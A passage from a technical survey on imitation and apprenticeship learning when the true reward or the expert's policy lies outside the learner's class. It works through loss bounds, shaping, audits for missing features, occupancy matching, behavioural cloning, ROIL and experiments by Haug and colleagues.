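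The first term favours small weights and the second favours weights that remove the harmful part of the reward. The cautious demonstration in the corridor shows the conflict.

| Weight on the middle cell | D(w) | Total for δ = 1 | Total for δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 6.2 | 14.2 |

When the mismatch δ is 1, the best weight is 1 and the learner can lose up to 5.2. The best weight stays at 1 until δ reaches 4.1, then drops to zero. At that point the match is so loose that it allows the worst policy in the corridor, so matching the feature no longer gives any protection.

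The same trade-off appears in work on generative adversarial networks, which train a generator of artificial data against discriminators, functions meant to distinguish its output from real data. The discriminators define an integral probability metric, which is the largest difference between a test function's averages under two distributions, over all test functions in a class. Ho and Ermon note that feature matching uses a metric of this type. If the test functions are linear in the features, with weight vectors of length at most 1, the metric equals the Euclidean distance between the feature expectations.

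Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs*, ask how much such a metric d reveals about a function g outside the class. Let ε(r) be the largest error that remains when a combination of test functions with total absolute weight r approximates g. They prove that the averages of g under the two distributions differ by at most

inf over r ≥ 0 of [ 2ε(r) + r·d ].

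This is the closest published counterpart of the tolerance formula. It uses twice the largest error where L(δ) uses D(w), because the two distributions can be anything, whereas occupancies must obey the dynamics. Zhang and colleagues also show that if doubling r halves the remaining error, the bound shrinks with the square root of d, so a match 100 times closer makes the bound only 10 times smaller. For a fixed class, a lemma in *An error analysis of generative adversarial networks for learning distributions* (2021) shows that replacing one set of test functions with another changes the metric by at most twice the approximation error. Multiplying that limit by 1/(1−γ) gives the residual term of the earlier bound.

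*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) applies the idea to imitation, but assumes that the true reward is a combination of the discriminators. The value gap is then at most 1/(1−γ) times the metric times the smallest total weight needed to write the reward as such a combination. If the discriminators are all constants, the metric is always zero, but the value gap can still be large, as in the example of the two roads.

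Longer feature lists need more demonstrations. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (2019) covers the extreme case, where every bounded function is allowed as a test and learning from a reasonable number of samples is impossible. In the tolerance formula, adding features tends to lower D(w) and, for a fixed number of demonstrations, to raise δ.

A single distance also does not show how much the answer depends on the starting point. Kulynych and Asoodeh (2026), in *Integral Probability Boundaries*, consider a classifier tested on three groups in the proportions 70, 20 and 10 per cent, then used where the proportions are 40, 20 and 40, with its performance within each group unchanged. If it scored 0.5 in testing, the metric only guarantees a new score between 0.2 and 0.8. Using the test score, through a multiplier much like w, narrows the range to between 0.29 and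 0.71. The worst-case loss in the corridor similarly depends on the demonstration.

### Misfit that costs nothing

The formula for L also explains why the driver's preference for quiet did no harm in the three-state example. The reward there was 0.9 in the fast lane, 0.8 in the slow lane and 0.4 on the grass, which equals

0.2·speed + 0.4·road + 0.3.

With the weights (0.2, 0.4), the residual is 0.3 in every state. That is three times the largest error of the best-fitting weights, (0.6, 0.4), so the largest-error bound rises from 2 to 6. But a constant reward adds the same amount to every policy's value, so D(w) is zero. A learner that matches to within δ therefore loses at most 0.45δ, where 0.45 is the length of the weight vector. Zhang and colleagues account for this in their definitions by allowing a constant to be added to any combination of test functions without penalty.

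Constants belong to a larger family of harmless rewards. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called a potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced this potential-based shaping in 1999 as a way to give a learner hints without changing which policies are optimal. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the short proof. Over a run of T steps, the discounted additions telescope to

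γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The first term vanishes as T grows, and the second depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not affect. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests thinking of the potential as credit assigned to each state, so that any run starting in s loses Φ(s) in total. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a constant reward c is the special case Φ(s) = c/(γ−1).

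Shaping terms can put a reward far outside the feature span. Suppose γ = 0.99 and a van starts in a valley. It can move between the valley and a hilltop, or wait in either place. The designer's only feature is "moving". The true reward is 0.3 for moving plus a fuel term, which subtracts reward when the van climbs and adds reward back when it descends.

| Action | True reward | Moving | Residual for w = 0.3 |
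|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in the valley | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Climb | −0.294 | 1 | −0.594 |
| Wait on the hill | 0.006 | 0 | 0.006 |
| Descend | 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 |

The feature gives climbing and descending the same reward, but their true rewards differ by 1.194, so no weight can bring the largest error below 0.597. The largest-error bound is then 2 × 0.597 × 100 = 119. The true loss from exact matching is zero, however, because the residuals in the last column are a shaping term, with a potential of 0 in the valley and −0.6 on the hill, and add nothing to the value of any policy that starts in the valley. A policy's value is 0.3 times its discounted number of moves, which ranges from 0 to 100.

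If the expert climbs once and stays on the hill, its total for moving is 1 and its value is −0.294 + 0.006 × 99 = 0.3. A learner could match that total by waiting in the valley in 99 per cent of runs and driving up and down for ever in the rest. This mixture is also worth 0.3, although it spends its time in almost entirely different places from the expert.

If some policy can reach every state, exact matching is lossless for every possible expert only when R* is a weighted sum of the features plus a shaping term. If matching never loses value for any expert, swapping expert and learner shows that two policies with the same feature totals always have equal values. So R* must assign zero to every change in occupancy that preserves both the flow constraints and the feature totals. R* is therefore a linear combination of the features and the flow constraints' coefficients, and the flow part is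 a shaping term. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves a related converse, that two rewards differ only by shaping if their returns differ by the same constant on every possible run.

For a particular expert, other kinds of misfit can also be harmless. D(w) is zero whenever no policy has a lower value than the expert's under the residual. In the two-road example, if the expert had taken the noisy road, the feature would fit the reward just as badly, but a learner that matched the expert's feature expectations would do at least as well as the expert.

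The argument requires runs that never end. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the usual safeguard in tasks with terminal states is to set the potential to zero at those states, and a constant reward breaks this condition. With γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 0.1 per step, the total discounted penalty is 0.96 for a run that ends after 10 steps and 6.3 for one that ends after 100. A designer can fix this by adding "still running" as a feature, so that policies with matching feature expectations incur the same total from the constant.

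### Wrong values and right choices

Shaping is harmless because it leaves differences between policies' values unchanged. A learner that sees rewards can tolerate misfit that changes these differences, as long as the best action still ranks first. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, study this in bandits, where a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees that action's reward.

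In their example, two actions have rewards of 20 and 3, and the learner models them as 3θ and θ for a single unknown θ. The best such model is off by 2.75 on each action. Least squares sets θ to a weighted average of 20/3 and 3, whatever the mix of past actions, so θ lies between 3 and 6.7. Any positive θ ranks the first action higher, so the learner chooses correctly.

The size of the model's error is a poor guide to whether the learner will choose well. If the rewards are 20 and 18, the best model is wrong by 8.5, much more than the difference of 2 between the rewards. The fitted θ is still positive, so the learner chooses the better action. If the rewards are 20 and −1, the error is smaller, at 5.75, but a learner whose data came only from the second action would fit θ = −1 and keep choosing that action.

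Banerjee and Gopalan turn this into a test for d features. The test fits the model exactly to every set of d actions whose feature vectors are linearly independent. If each fit ranks the truly best action first, every least-squares fit to noiseless rewards will too. They also prove that when rewards are noisy and the test includes a small margin, two standard algorithms lose a total reward that grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. In worst-case results for the same size of misfit, the loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

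They extend the idea to decision processes with a fixed number of steps. The learner fits long-run action values by least squares, working backwards from the last step. Suppose the fit for each step ranks the best action first in every state whenever the fit for the next step does. Then, given a similar margin and enough episodes, the learner finds the optimal policy with high probability, however large the errors in the values.

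The analogy with apprenticeship learning is limited because the bandit learner observes rewards and picks the action with the highest predicted reward, whereas a feature-matching learner observes no rewards and matches the expert's feature totals. A misfit between the reward and the features that is harmless to either learner can still harm the other. For example, the rewards 20 and −1 can mislead the bandit learner, but they do not harm the matching learner, because the two actions have different features and the feature total therefore determines how often the expert took each.

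Now suppose the first two actions have rewards 20 and 18, and add a third action with feature value 2 and reward 1. The bandit learner still chooses correctly. But an expert that divides its time equally between the first two actions averages a feature value of 2 and a reward of 19. A learner that always takes the third action matches the expert's average feature value but earns 18 less per round.

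### Auditing a suspected missing feature

A designer often has a specific worry, such as noise or wear on the brakes. Call the suspected feature ψ and suppose that the true reward is w·φ + vψ, where w is unknown and |v| is at most some limit b. Among matched policies, only the total of ψ can then affect the value. The designer solves the linear program twice, with ψ in place of R*, once to minimise and once to maximise

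Σ ψ(s,a) x(s,a)

under the same flow and matching constraints. If the results are m and M, no matched policy can lose more than b(M − m).

This calculation requires the transition probabilities, the starting distribution, the value of ψ for every state and action, the limit b, and the expert's totals for the listed features. It doesn't require the expert's total for ψ. If the demonstrations record ψ, the designer can add it to the list and match it. The audit is most useful when the demonstrations don't record ψ, or when the designer is deciding whether to record it.

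| Problem | Suspected feature | Range among matched policies | Weight limit | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-state driving | Any feature of the state | A single value | Any | 0 |
| Two roads | 1 on road A, −1 on road B | −99 to 99 | 0.1 | 19.8 |
| Corridor, best policy shown | Being in cell 5 | 0.20 to 4.31 | 1 | 4.1 |
| Corridor, best policy shown | Signed distance from the middle | −6.20 to 6.20 | 1 | 12.4 |
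| Corridor, cautious policy shown | Signed distance from the middle | −2.09 to 2.09 | 1 | 4.2 |

If the range is a single value, the listed features already determine the total of ψ, so adding ψ to the list would not constrain the learner further. A wide range means that the total of ψ can vary widely even when the learner matches the demonstrations' totals, though a particular learner may still happen to match the expert on ψ.

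Feature totals estimated from a finite number of demonstrations may not exactly match those of any policy, so the program may have no solution. Allowing each total to differ from its estimate by up to a tolerance fixes this. If the tolerance covers both the estimation error and the learner's mismatch, the loss is at most b(M − m) plus the largest mismatch times the sum of the absolute weights on the listed features. To use this bound, the designer also needs a limit on those weights.

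The main practical obstacle is the size of the linear program. Syed and colleagues estimate that a typical solver's worst-case time grows as about the 3.5th power of the number of constraints and variables, though they note that solvers are usually much faster. By that estimate, doubling the side of a square grid quadruples the number of constraints and variables and multiplies the worst-case time by 128. Kamoutsi and colleagues make large problems manageable by restricting both the occupancies and the value functions to combinations of a few chosen ones.

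An audit that searches only some occupancies can miss the worst matched policy and make the range too narrow. If it instead searches only some multipliers w and u, the range can be too wide, but the bound is still valid as long as the dual inequalities hold for every state and action.

The audit covers only the features the designer thinks of. In the corridor, a designer who suspects only cell 5 finds a largest loss of 4.1, a third of the true figure. A designer who suspects all four hidden cells, with weight limits of 1 for the end cells and 0.5 for the other two, could audit each separately and add the results. Calculated from the expert's lead or shortfall on each cell, the sum is 12.4, which is exact because the mirror-image policy is the worst case for all four cells at once. In general, different policies are the worst case for different features, so the sum overstates the loss.

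## Guarantees that do not assume the right reward class or policy class

An audit covers only the features that a designer thinks to suspect. With a guarantee for every bounded reward, the designer would not need to identify those features. Learning theorists call a guarantee agnostic if it does not assume that the truth lies in the learner's class. In imitation learning, the true reward may lie outside the learner's reward class, and the expert's policy may lie outside its policy class.

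Either class can be wrong without the other being wrong. In the corridor where the learner sees only the middle cell, no weight on that cell improves the fit to the true reward. Yet the expert's policy is to step right wherever possible, which a learner can copy without using any features. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the opposite example of a humanoid robot learning to dunk a basketball. A designer can easily include a reward for getting the ball into the hoop, but a robot that can't jump like a person has no policy that matches the expert's.

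### Matching every visit

The residual costs a learner nothing if the learner visits every state exactly as often as the expert does. Let p(s) again be the share of a policy's discounted visits that go to state s, and let d be the sum of |p_E(s) − p_π(s)| over all states. For every reward between −1 and 1, the policy loss is then at most d/(1−γ). This bound contains no features, weights or residual. (If the reward depends on the action too, the sum runs over state-action pairs.)

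Ho and Ermon show that inverse reinforcement learning also recovers a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy when the learner can choose any reward function without a penalty for complexity. They explain that exact matching is impractical in large problems because a finite set of demonstrations misses most state-action pairs, and the learner could never visit the missing ones.

The number of demonstrations is the main cost, and it is worth deriving for both methods. Start with k feature totals and a realizable reward whose absolute weights sum to at most 1. Multiplied by 1−γ, each total from a single demonstration lies between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality then implies that, with probability at least 95 per cent, the averages over m demonstrations are all within √(ln(40k)/(2m)) of the truth. A learner that comes as close as possible to these averages is within the same distance of them,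 because the expert's own policy is. The two errors add up to a loss of at most

√(2 ln(40k)/m) / (1−γ).

For a whole occupancy, the errors accumulate over the states. The share of visits to state s in one demonstration is a random number between 0 and 1 with mean p_E(s), so its variance is at most p_E(s). The average over m demonstrations therefore has an expected absolute error of at most √(p_E(s)/m). Adding these up over S states and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives √(S/m), since the shares sum to 1. McDiarmid's inequality adds √(2 ln 20/m) for 95 per cent confidence, and the learner's own mismatch doubles the total, so the loss is at most

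2(√S + √(2 ln 20)) / (√m (1−γ)).

At γ = 0.9, keeping the loss below 1 takes about 1,200 demonstrations with 10 features and 464,000 with 1,000 states. The first number would rise to 1,700 with 100 features, and the second would rise to 4.2 million with 10,000 states.

The logarithmic bound does not cover every reward when the features are 1,000 indicators, one per state. It requires the absolute weights to sum to at most 1, and a reward of size 1 in each state has weights that sum to 1,000. In general, a better learner cannot avoid linear growth in the number of samples either. Suppose a fork leads to 1,000 roads and the expert picks one at random, with unknown probabilities. Matching the expert under every reward requires estimating those probabilities, and by a standard result in statistics, the number of samples this takes is proportional to the number of outcomes.

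Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how well the features can represent the true reward. With a representation error of ε_R, feature matching has an extra loss of up to 2ε_R per step. The table compares the two bounds for 10 features and 1,000 states, again with every loss multiplied by 1−γ.

| Demonstrations | Bound for feature matching | Bound for occupancy matching | ε_R at which they are equal |
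|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.035 + 2ε_R | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 1 million | 0.0035 + 2ε_R | 0.068 | 0.032 |
| 100 million | 0.0003 + 2ε_R | 0.0068 | 0.0032 |

With 10,000 demonstrations, matching the whole occupancy gives the better guarantee only if the features are very poor, with an error above 0.32, which is nearly a third of the largest possible reward.

### Richer discriminators

Training a neural network to detect differences between learner and expert is a middle course between comparing them on ten features and comparing them on every state. Ho and Ermon's method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a discriminator to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's, and trains the learner to make the two indistinguishable. With a perfect discriminator, this minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions of state-action pairs, which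 is zero only if the distributions are identical.

*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* proves that, for every bounded reward, a divergence of at most η limits the loss to order √η/(1−γ). For rewards between −1 and 1, Pinsker's inequality gives a constant of 2√2, so a divergence of 0.0001 limits the loss to about 0.28 when γ = 0.9.

A real discriminator network has limited size and detects only the differences it can represent, so its guarantee again depends on the reward class. If it fails to separate learner from expert, the designer can't tell whether the two agree or the network is too weak. An unlimited discriminator can perfectly separate two finite samples from a continuous space even if they come from the same policy, because the samples almost never share a point.

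*Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (Ho, Gupta and Ermon, 2016) describes an apprenticeship algorithm that accepts any class of cost functions, although its experiments use linear ones. The algorithm still assumes that the true cost belongs to the chosen class. A larger class makes this assumption more plausible, but only a class containing every bounded function removes it. With that class, the learner is again matching the expert's whole occupancy measure and needs enough demonstrations to do so.

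### Copying actions instead of totals

Much of the effort in occupancy matching goes into estimating how often the expert visits each state. A learner can avoid this by copying what the expert does in each state and letting the environment determine the visits. Syed and Schapire analysed this approach, which others call behavioural cloning, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* (2010). They criticised the linear-reward assumption behind earlier methods, including their own, and assumed only that the reward lies between 0 and a maximum R_max.

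Their setting has a fixed number of steps H and no discounting. For each step, an ordinary classification algorithm receives the demonstrated states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. Suppose that at every step the resulting deterministic policy disagrees with the expert's action with probability at most ε, averaged over the states the expert visits. Then the policy loss is at most

2√ε · H² · R_max.

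One mistake can take the learner into states that the expert never visits, where the classifier's error rate does not apply, so the proof counts any run with a mistake as losing the full HR_max. If the expert is deterministic, a run of H steps contains a mistake with probability at most εH, so the loss is at most εH²R_max, without the square root.

A randomised expert takes more work, because the classifier must commit to a single action where the expert uses several.

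1. Choose a threshold c, and call a state good if the expert takes the learner's action there with probability at least 1 − c. Other states make up at most ε/c of the expert's visits at each step, since otherwise the disagreement rate would exceed ε.
2. Compare the expert with an intermediate policy that acts like the expert in good states and like the learner elsewhere. They differ only outside the good states, which costs at most (ε/c)H²R_max.
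3. Compare the intermediate policy with the learner. They disagree with probability at most c at each step, which costs at most cH²R_max. The sum of the two costs is smallest at c = √ε.

The bound improves when the expert is close to optimal. If the expert's value is Δ below the best possible, the learner's loss relative to the expert is at most 4εH³R_max + Δ. Syed and Schapire explain this using an optimal expert who chooses between two actions by a fair coin toss in every state. Any deterministic policy that copies this expert disagrees with it half the time, but loses no value because both actions must be optimal.

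For H = 10, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.0001, the general bound is 2, while the maximum possible loss is HR_max = 10. The bound falls to 0.4 for an optimal expert and to 0.01 for a deterministic one. The bound for an exactly optimal expert is smaller than the general bound whenever the general bound is below HR_max, because both equal HR_max at ε = 1/(4H²).

This approach moves the assumption from the reward class to the policy class. The error rate ε includes the error of the best classifier in that class, so if the class cannot express the expert's behaviour, more data won't remove the resulting loss. But this misfit is much easier to check than the representation error ε_R, which can't be computed without the true reward. A designer can count how often the classifier disagrees with held-out demonstrations.

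The bound on the loss grows faster with the horizon for cloning than for matching the expert's visits. In the discounted setting, *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* proves a bound for cloning proportional to 1/(1−γ)² and gives an example where this growth is unavoidable. The bound for matching visits is proportional to 1/(1−γ).

Cloning can still need far fewer demonstrations than occupancy matching. Suppose the expert is deterministic and the learner tabulates the expert's action in every demonstrated state. The learner then follows the expert until it reaches a state missing from the table. If a run visits state s with probability q, the probability that m complete demonstrations miss s and the next run visits it is q(1−q)^m, which is at most 1/(em), where e ≈ 2.718. Summing over all S states shows that the learner reaches a missing state with probability at most S/(em).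 For any reward between −1 and 1, a learner that reaches one loses at most 2/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9 with 1,000 states, about 7,400 demonstrations therefore keep the average loss below 1.

### Combining action constraints with matching

*ROIL* (Doko, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses both the expert's actions, which feature matching ignores, and the features, which cloning ignores. The method, robust offline imitation learning, assumes a deterministic expert and considers only policies that take the demonstrated action in every demonstrated state. The linear program enforces this by setting x(s,a) to zero for every other action in those states.

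Any of the remaining policies could be the expert's. The learner picks the one that minimises its largest shortfall in value from any of them, under any linear combination of the features whose weights sum to at most 1 in absolute value. That policy's feature totals are at the centre of the smallest cube that contains the totals of all the remaining policies. With k features, finding it takes 2k planning problems, one for each feature and sign, and then one linear program.

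The reward class affects only the choice among the remaining policies. If the demonstrations cover every state, only one policy remains, and it has the same occupancy as the expert's. It therefore has the same value as the expert's under any reward, even one outside the span of the features.

Partial coverage can also help, especially in a variant that Doko and colleagues suggest, which also keeps the feature totals close to the demonstrated ones. In the corridor, suppose the learner matches the best policy's total of 0.54 visits to the middle cell and knows the expert's action in one cell, which may be the middle one. Solving the worst-case linear program with this extra constraint gives the following results.

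| Known action | Lowest value of a matched policy | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6.20 | 12.4 |
| Right from cell 4 | −0.98 | 7.2 |
| Right from cell 3 | 0.98 | 5.2 |
| Right from cell 2 | 6.20 | 0 |

Cell 2 is the most informative, although the expert spends little time there. A learner that always steps right from cell 2 must pass through the middle whenever it starts in cell 1 or 2. These passes and the runs that start in the middle account for the whole total of 0.54, so the learner can never return to the middle and has to stay on the right.

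Without the extra requirement on feature totals, omitting one state from the demonstrations can cause a large loss even if the reward is in the span of the features. Doko and colleagues give an example with a start state from which one action leads permanently to a good state, worth 1 per step, and the other to a bad state, worth −1. If the demonstrations show only the expert's action in the good state, their basic method chooses each action in the start state half the time. At γ = 0.9, it earns 0 on average while the expert earns 9. A matching learner would favor the good state because that state dominates the data.

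The paper also contains an example in which LPAL and GAIL fail to recover the expert although the data cover every state. The features include an indicator for every state-action pair, so their span contains every reward and the failure is not due to reward misfit. The two methods fail because they match the frequencies in the data, where two states appear equally often, while the expert visits one of them more often than the other. The method of Doko and colleagues uses only the actions, so the shifted frequencies do not harm it.

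### When the learner cannot act like the expert

All the guarantees for matching so far assume that some available policy reproduces the expert's totals. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues point out that much of the theory of imitation, including work by Swamy and colleagues, relies on this assumption. Their own analysis allows an expert outside the policy class but still assumes that the true reward is inside the reward class.

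Their algorithm plays a version of Syed and Schapire's game between learner and adversary. For efficiency, the learner trains from states in the expert's demonstrations instead of exploring the whole environment. But a learner that can't do what the expert does may train in states it could never reach on its own.

The main condition, reward-agnostic policy completeness, limits how much this matters. The advantage of an action is the gain from taking it once and then following the current policy, compared with following the current policy throughout. The condition compares two averages over states drawn from the expert's visits, the average advantage of the best action in each state and the largest average advantage that a single policy in the learner's class can achieve. The completeness error ε_Π is the first average minus the second, maximized over current policies in the policy class and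 rewards in the reward class.

With unlimited expert data and rewards between 0 and 1, the learner's loss over H steps is at most

Hε_Π + H²ε + H√(ln|ℛ|/n),

where ε is the accuracy of the policy search, n is the number of rounds and |ℛ| is the size of the reward class. More computation reduces the last two terms but not the first. Suppose that in one in ten of the expert's states the learner lacks the best action and its best substitute gives up 0.5 units of long-run reward. If no other policy or reward in the classes is worse, ε_Π is 0.05, and over 100 steps the first term is 5.

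ε_Π measures lost value, whereas the error rate in cloning measures how often the learner's actions differ from the expert's. A robot that replaces the dunk with an equally good layup loses no value. But if the reward class also contains a reward for jumping high, the layup is no longer a good substitute. Enlarging the reward class to make sure it includes the true reward can therefore increase the completeness error.

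The bound can be extended to a true reward outside the class. Since it holds for every reward in the class, one can apply it to the reward that best fits the true one, then add the loss due to the residual, which is the difference between the two. If the residual is at most ε_R in absolute value everywhere, it adds at most 2Hε_R to the loss, where H is the horizon. The resulting guarantee has separate terms for misspecification of the reward class and of the policy class.

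### Asking the expert for more help

*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) considers whether a more cooperative expert can make up for a limited policy class. The learner explores the environment, sees the rewards, and can ask for the expert's long-run value of any action in any state. Since the learner sees the rewards, only the policy class can be wrong.

If the expert's policy is in the class, such queries are very useful. The existing algorithm AggreVaTe gets within ε of the expert's value after on the order of (H²/ε²) · ln|Π| runs, where H is the number of steps and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. In each run, it makes one query for each available action. With 31 steps, two actions, about a billion policies and ε = 1/4, it needs about 320,000 runs and 640,000 queries, up to a constant factor.

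If the expert is outside the class, the advantage can disappear. Li gives a lower bound, first published in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023), showing that a learner needs a number of queries proportional to |Π| itself. In the example above, that is about a billion, again up to a constant. The bound holds whether the learner queries the expert or a simulator of the environment.

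In the construction, which works like a combination lock, the learner's actions form a sequence of zeros and ones, and one hidden sequence earns a reward of 1. Any other sequence leads to a randomly chosen final state, out of exponentially many, where only one of two actions earns a reward of 1. The expert knows the right action in every final state, but each policy in the learner's class plays one fixed sequence.

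The expert can therefore still earn the full reward after almost any early action, so its values for those actions are all 1 and don't help the learner. To do well, the learner must either try sequences until it finds the hidden one or learn the right actions for exponentially many final states. The same argument applies if the learner asks for the expert's actions instead of values, provided the expert's choices between equally good actions don't reveal the sequence.

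Here the best policy in the class has the same value as the expert's, so the class has no misfit when misfit is measured by value. Li concludes that no efficient method can guarantee a loss close to the smallest loss in the class. A general guarantee has to use another measure of misfit, such as one that compares how the policies behave.

### Dropping both assumptions

Two results from 2025 do measure misfit by behaviour, and neither requires the true reward to lie in a class. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove one of them for a method they call STILE, which needs a finite policy class and known transition probabilities. It runs a tournament between policies. For each pair, one can take the set of state-action pairs that one policy visits more than the other and check which policy's share of visits to this set is closer to the expert's. For any reward between 0 and 1, the loss of the winning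 policy is at most

3/(1−γ) · min over π in Π of Σ |p_E(s,a) − p_π(s,a)|,

plus an estimation term that grows with √(ln|Π|/N), where N is the number of demonstrated state-action pairs.

Suppose the best available policy differs from the expert in 1 per cent of its visits. The sum is then 0.02, and at γ = 0.9 the misfit term is 0.6. That policy could lose at most 0.1, so the guarantee allows a loss six times as large.

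The estimation term depends on the size of the policy class through ln|Π|, which is about 14 for a million policies. For the class of all deterministic policies over 1,000 states and two actions, ln|Π| is 693, which is again proportional to the number of states. The tournament is also impractical for large classes, because a million policies make about 500 billion pairs to compare.

The other result needs no knowledge of the transition probabilities. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares whole runs instead of visits, and allows any reward whose total over a run lies between 0 and 1. If each state records the full history, as in a language model that sees all the text so far, the largest possible loss equals the total variation distance between the learner's runs and the expert's. This distance is the largest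 difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to the same set of runs. The loss reaches this value when the reward gives 1 at the end of every run that the expert produces more often than the learner, and 0 for all other runs.

They then adapt an existing statistical method, the ρ-estimator, to imitation. With n demonstrations, its loss is at most a constant times the sum of √(ln|Π|/n) and the smallest Hellinger distance between the expert's runs and those of any policy in the class Π. The constant does not depend on the number of steps. The Hellinger distance is another measure of how far apart two distributions are, and it is never smaller than the total variation distance.

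Ordinary cloning is less robust than the ρ-estimator, which caps the influence of each run. Cloning picks the policy that gives the demonstrated actions the highest total log-probability, so a policy that gives even one of them zero probability scores minus infinity, however well it matches the other runs. Rohatgi and colleagues show that even when no probability is close to zero, cloning can multiply the best available squared Hellinger distance by a factor of order H. If H = 100 and the best available Hellinger distance is 0.01, the learner's distance can be about 0.1, up to a constant.

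They also prove that any method which fits the steps one after another can incur a factor of order H, even with unlimited data. In that construction, the best policy's squared distance is only 2^(−H), so the absolute harm is tiny for long runs. Whether a larger misfit can cause the same problem for every such method is still an open question.

The ρ-estimator avoids the factor, but it must compare every pair of policies using products of H probability ratios, which is impractical for large classes. For models that choose each action from a weighted sum of fixed features, Rohatgi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can reduce the factor to a constant. When there are only two actions, their algorithm reduces the factor from H to about H/K in polynomial time, for any fixed K.

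*Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies learners that may stop imitating when the environment's dynamics have changed. Its original method keeps only policies that agree with every demonstration, which can exclude all the useful ones if the expert is outside the policy class. The extended version allows disagreements but penalizes each one.

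## What experiments show

The bounds limit how much value a feature-matching learner can lose, but they don't show how much it typically loses. An experiment to measure that must use a true reward that the learner's features cannot express, and score the learned policy under that reward. The founding papers don't include such an experiment.

Abbeel and Ng ran their main test on 128 × 128 grids divided into 64 square blocks. They gave each block a random reward, which was zero about nine times in ten, and gave the learner one indicator feature per block. The representation error was therefore zero in every run. The only misfit was in the policies of two competing methods, which learned a single set of action probabilities for each block and never reached the expert's value because this policy class was too limited.

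The driving study in "Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" had no true reward, so only the feature totals of the learner and the demonstrator can be compared. When the demonstrator tried to hit other cars, the learner spent 32 per cent of its time in the middle lane, compared with the demonstrator's 47 per cent, and collided slightly more often. Without a reward, the study cannot show whether these differences lowered the policy's value.

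Syed and Schapire's driving experiments also had no true reward. MWAL eliminated the bad expert's collisions and 8 off-road events per second. Another expert drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions. MWAL kept the speed and cut the collisions from 1.1 to 0.5 per second. These changes are improvements only if the assumed signs of the reward weights are right, and fewer collisions have no value by the fast driver's own standards.

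### Random views of a hundred features

Haug and colleagues tested this directly on grids of 20 × 20 cells, divided into 100 blocks of four. Each block had one true feature, and the true reward gave each feature a random weight. The learner received only mixtures of these features, produced by a random matrix, and the number of mixtures ranged from 1 to 100. They used five matrices for each number of mixtures, which gave 500 runs at each of three discount factors.

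In every run the teacher followed an optimal policy, and the learner matched its totals with the projection version of Abbeel and Ng's loop. The score was the learner's relative performance,

(V(π) − lowest value of any policy) / (highest value − lowest value),

so the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1.

Haug and colleagues plotted this score against the teaching risk ρ, the length of the part of the true weight vector that the learner cannot see. The scores varied less as the risk fell. But they were often high and varied little even at fairly large risks, so the researchers conclude that their bound is generally too conservative. High scores were easier to reach at higher discount factors.

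A rough calculation shows why the bound was so weak here. If the matrices favour no direction, a view with ℓ dimensions has a teaching risk ρ of about √(1 − ℓ/100), so reducing the risk from 1 to 0.5 takes 75 dimensions. The true weight vector has length 1 spread over 100 blocks. If the weights come from a normal distribution, the best and worst blocks have rewards of about 0.25 and −0.25, so the loss at γ = 0.9 cannot exceed about 5. The teaching-risk bound with the crude diameter is 14.1ρ, which stays above 5 until the view has about 88 dimensions and ρ falls below 0.35. For most of the views, the crude bound therefore exceeds any possible loss.

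The bound also assumes that the mismatch between teacher and learner points exactly along the hidden part of the weights. With 50 hidden dimensions, a mismatch in a random hidden direction would typically cause about a seventh of the loss of a perfectly aligned one. The teacher is optimal and the learner cannot do better, so the real mismatch is not random, but close alignment is still unlikely unless something in the problem causes it. The symmetry of the rewards causes it in the five-cell corridor.

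### Why scores rose with the discount factor

The last finding can hold even though the error term 2‖ε‖∞/(1−γ) grows with γ, because relative performance divides the loss by the range of possible values, which usually grows at about the same rate.

Suppose one state gives a reward of 1 per step and every other state gives none. The expert reaches the rewarding state after 3 steps and stays there. The learner can observe its position only imprecisely and takes 13 steps to reach that state.

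| γ | Expert's value | Learner's value | Loss | Relative performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.29 | 2.54 | 4.75 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 97.03 | 87.75 | 9.28 | 0.90 |

The loss nearly doubles while the score rises from 0.35 to 0.90. Haug and colleagues explain their result similarly. With heavy discounting the learner must find rewarding states quickly, but with light discounting it only needs to know where one is, even if it is far away.

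This finding applies to delays, which a long run makes up for, but not to permanent mistakes. On the two roads, a learner that takes the noisy road scores 0 at every discount factor, and so does the mirror-image policy in the corridor. The grids had no irreversible choices of this kind, so the finding is not evidence that long horizons make misfit harmless in general.

### Which feature to teach

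Haug and colleagues also tested their rule for adding features, which picks the feature that lowers the teaching risk most. They first used 10 × 10 grids with a few high-reward blocks, a few obstacles with large penalties, and rewards near zero elsewhere. The learner began with a random five-dimensional view. In most of 100 runs, the rule first added the feature for a high-reward block or an obstacle.

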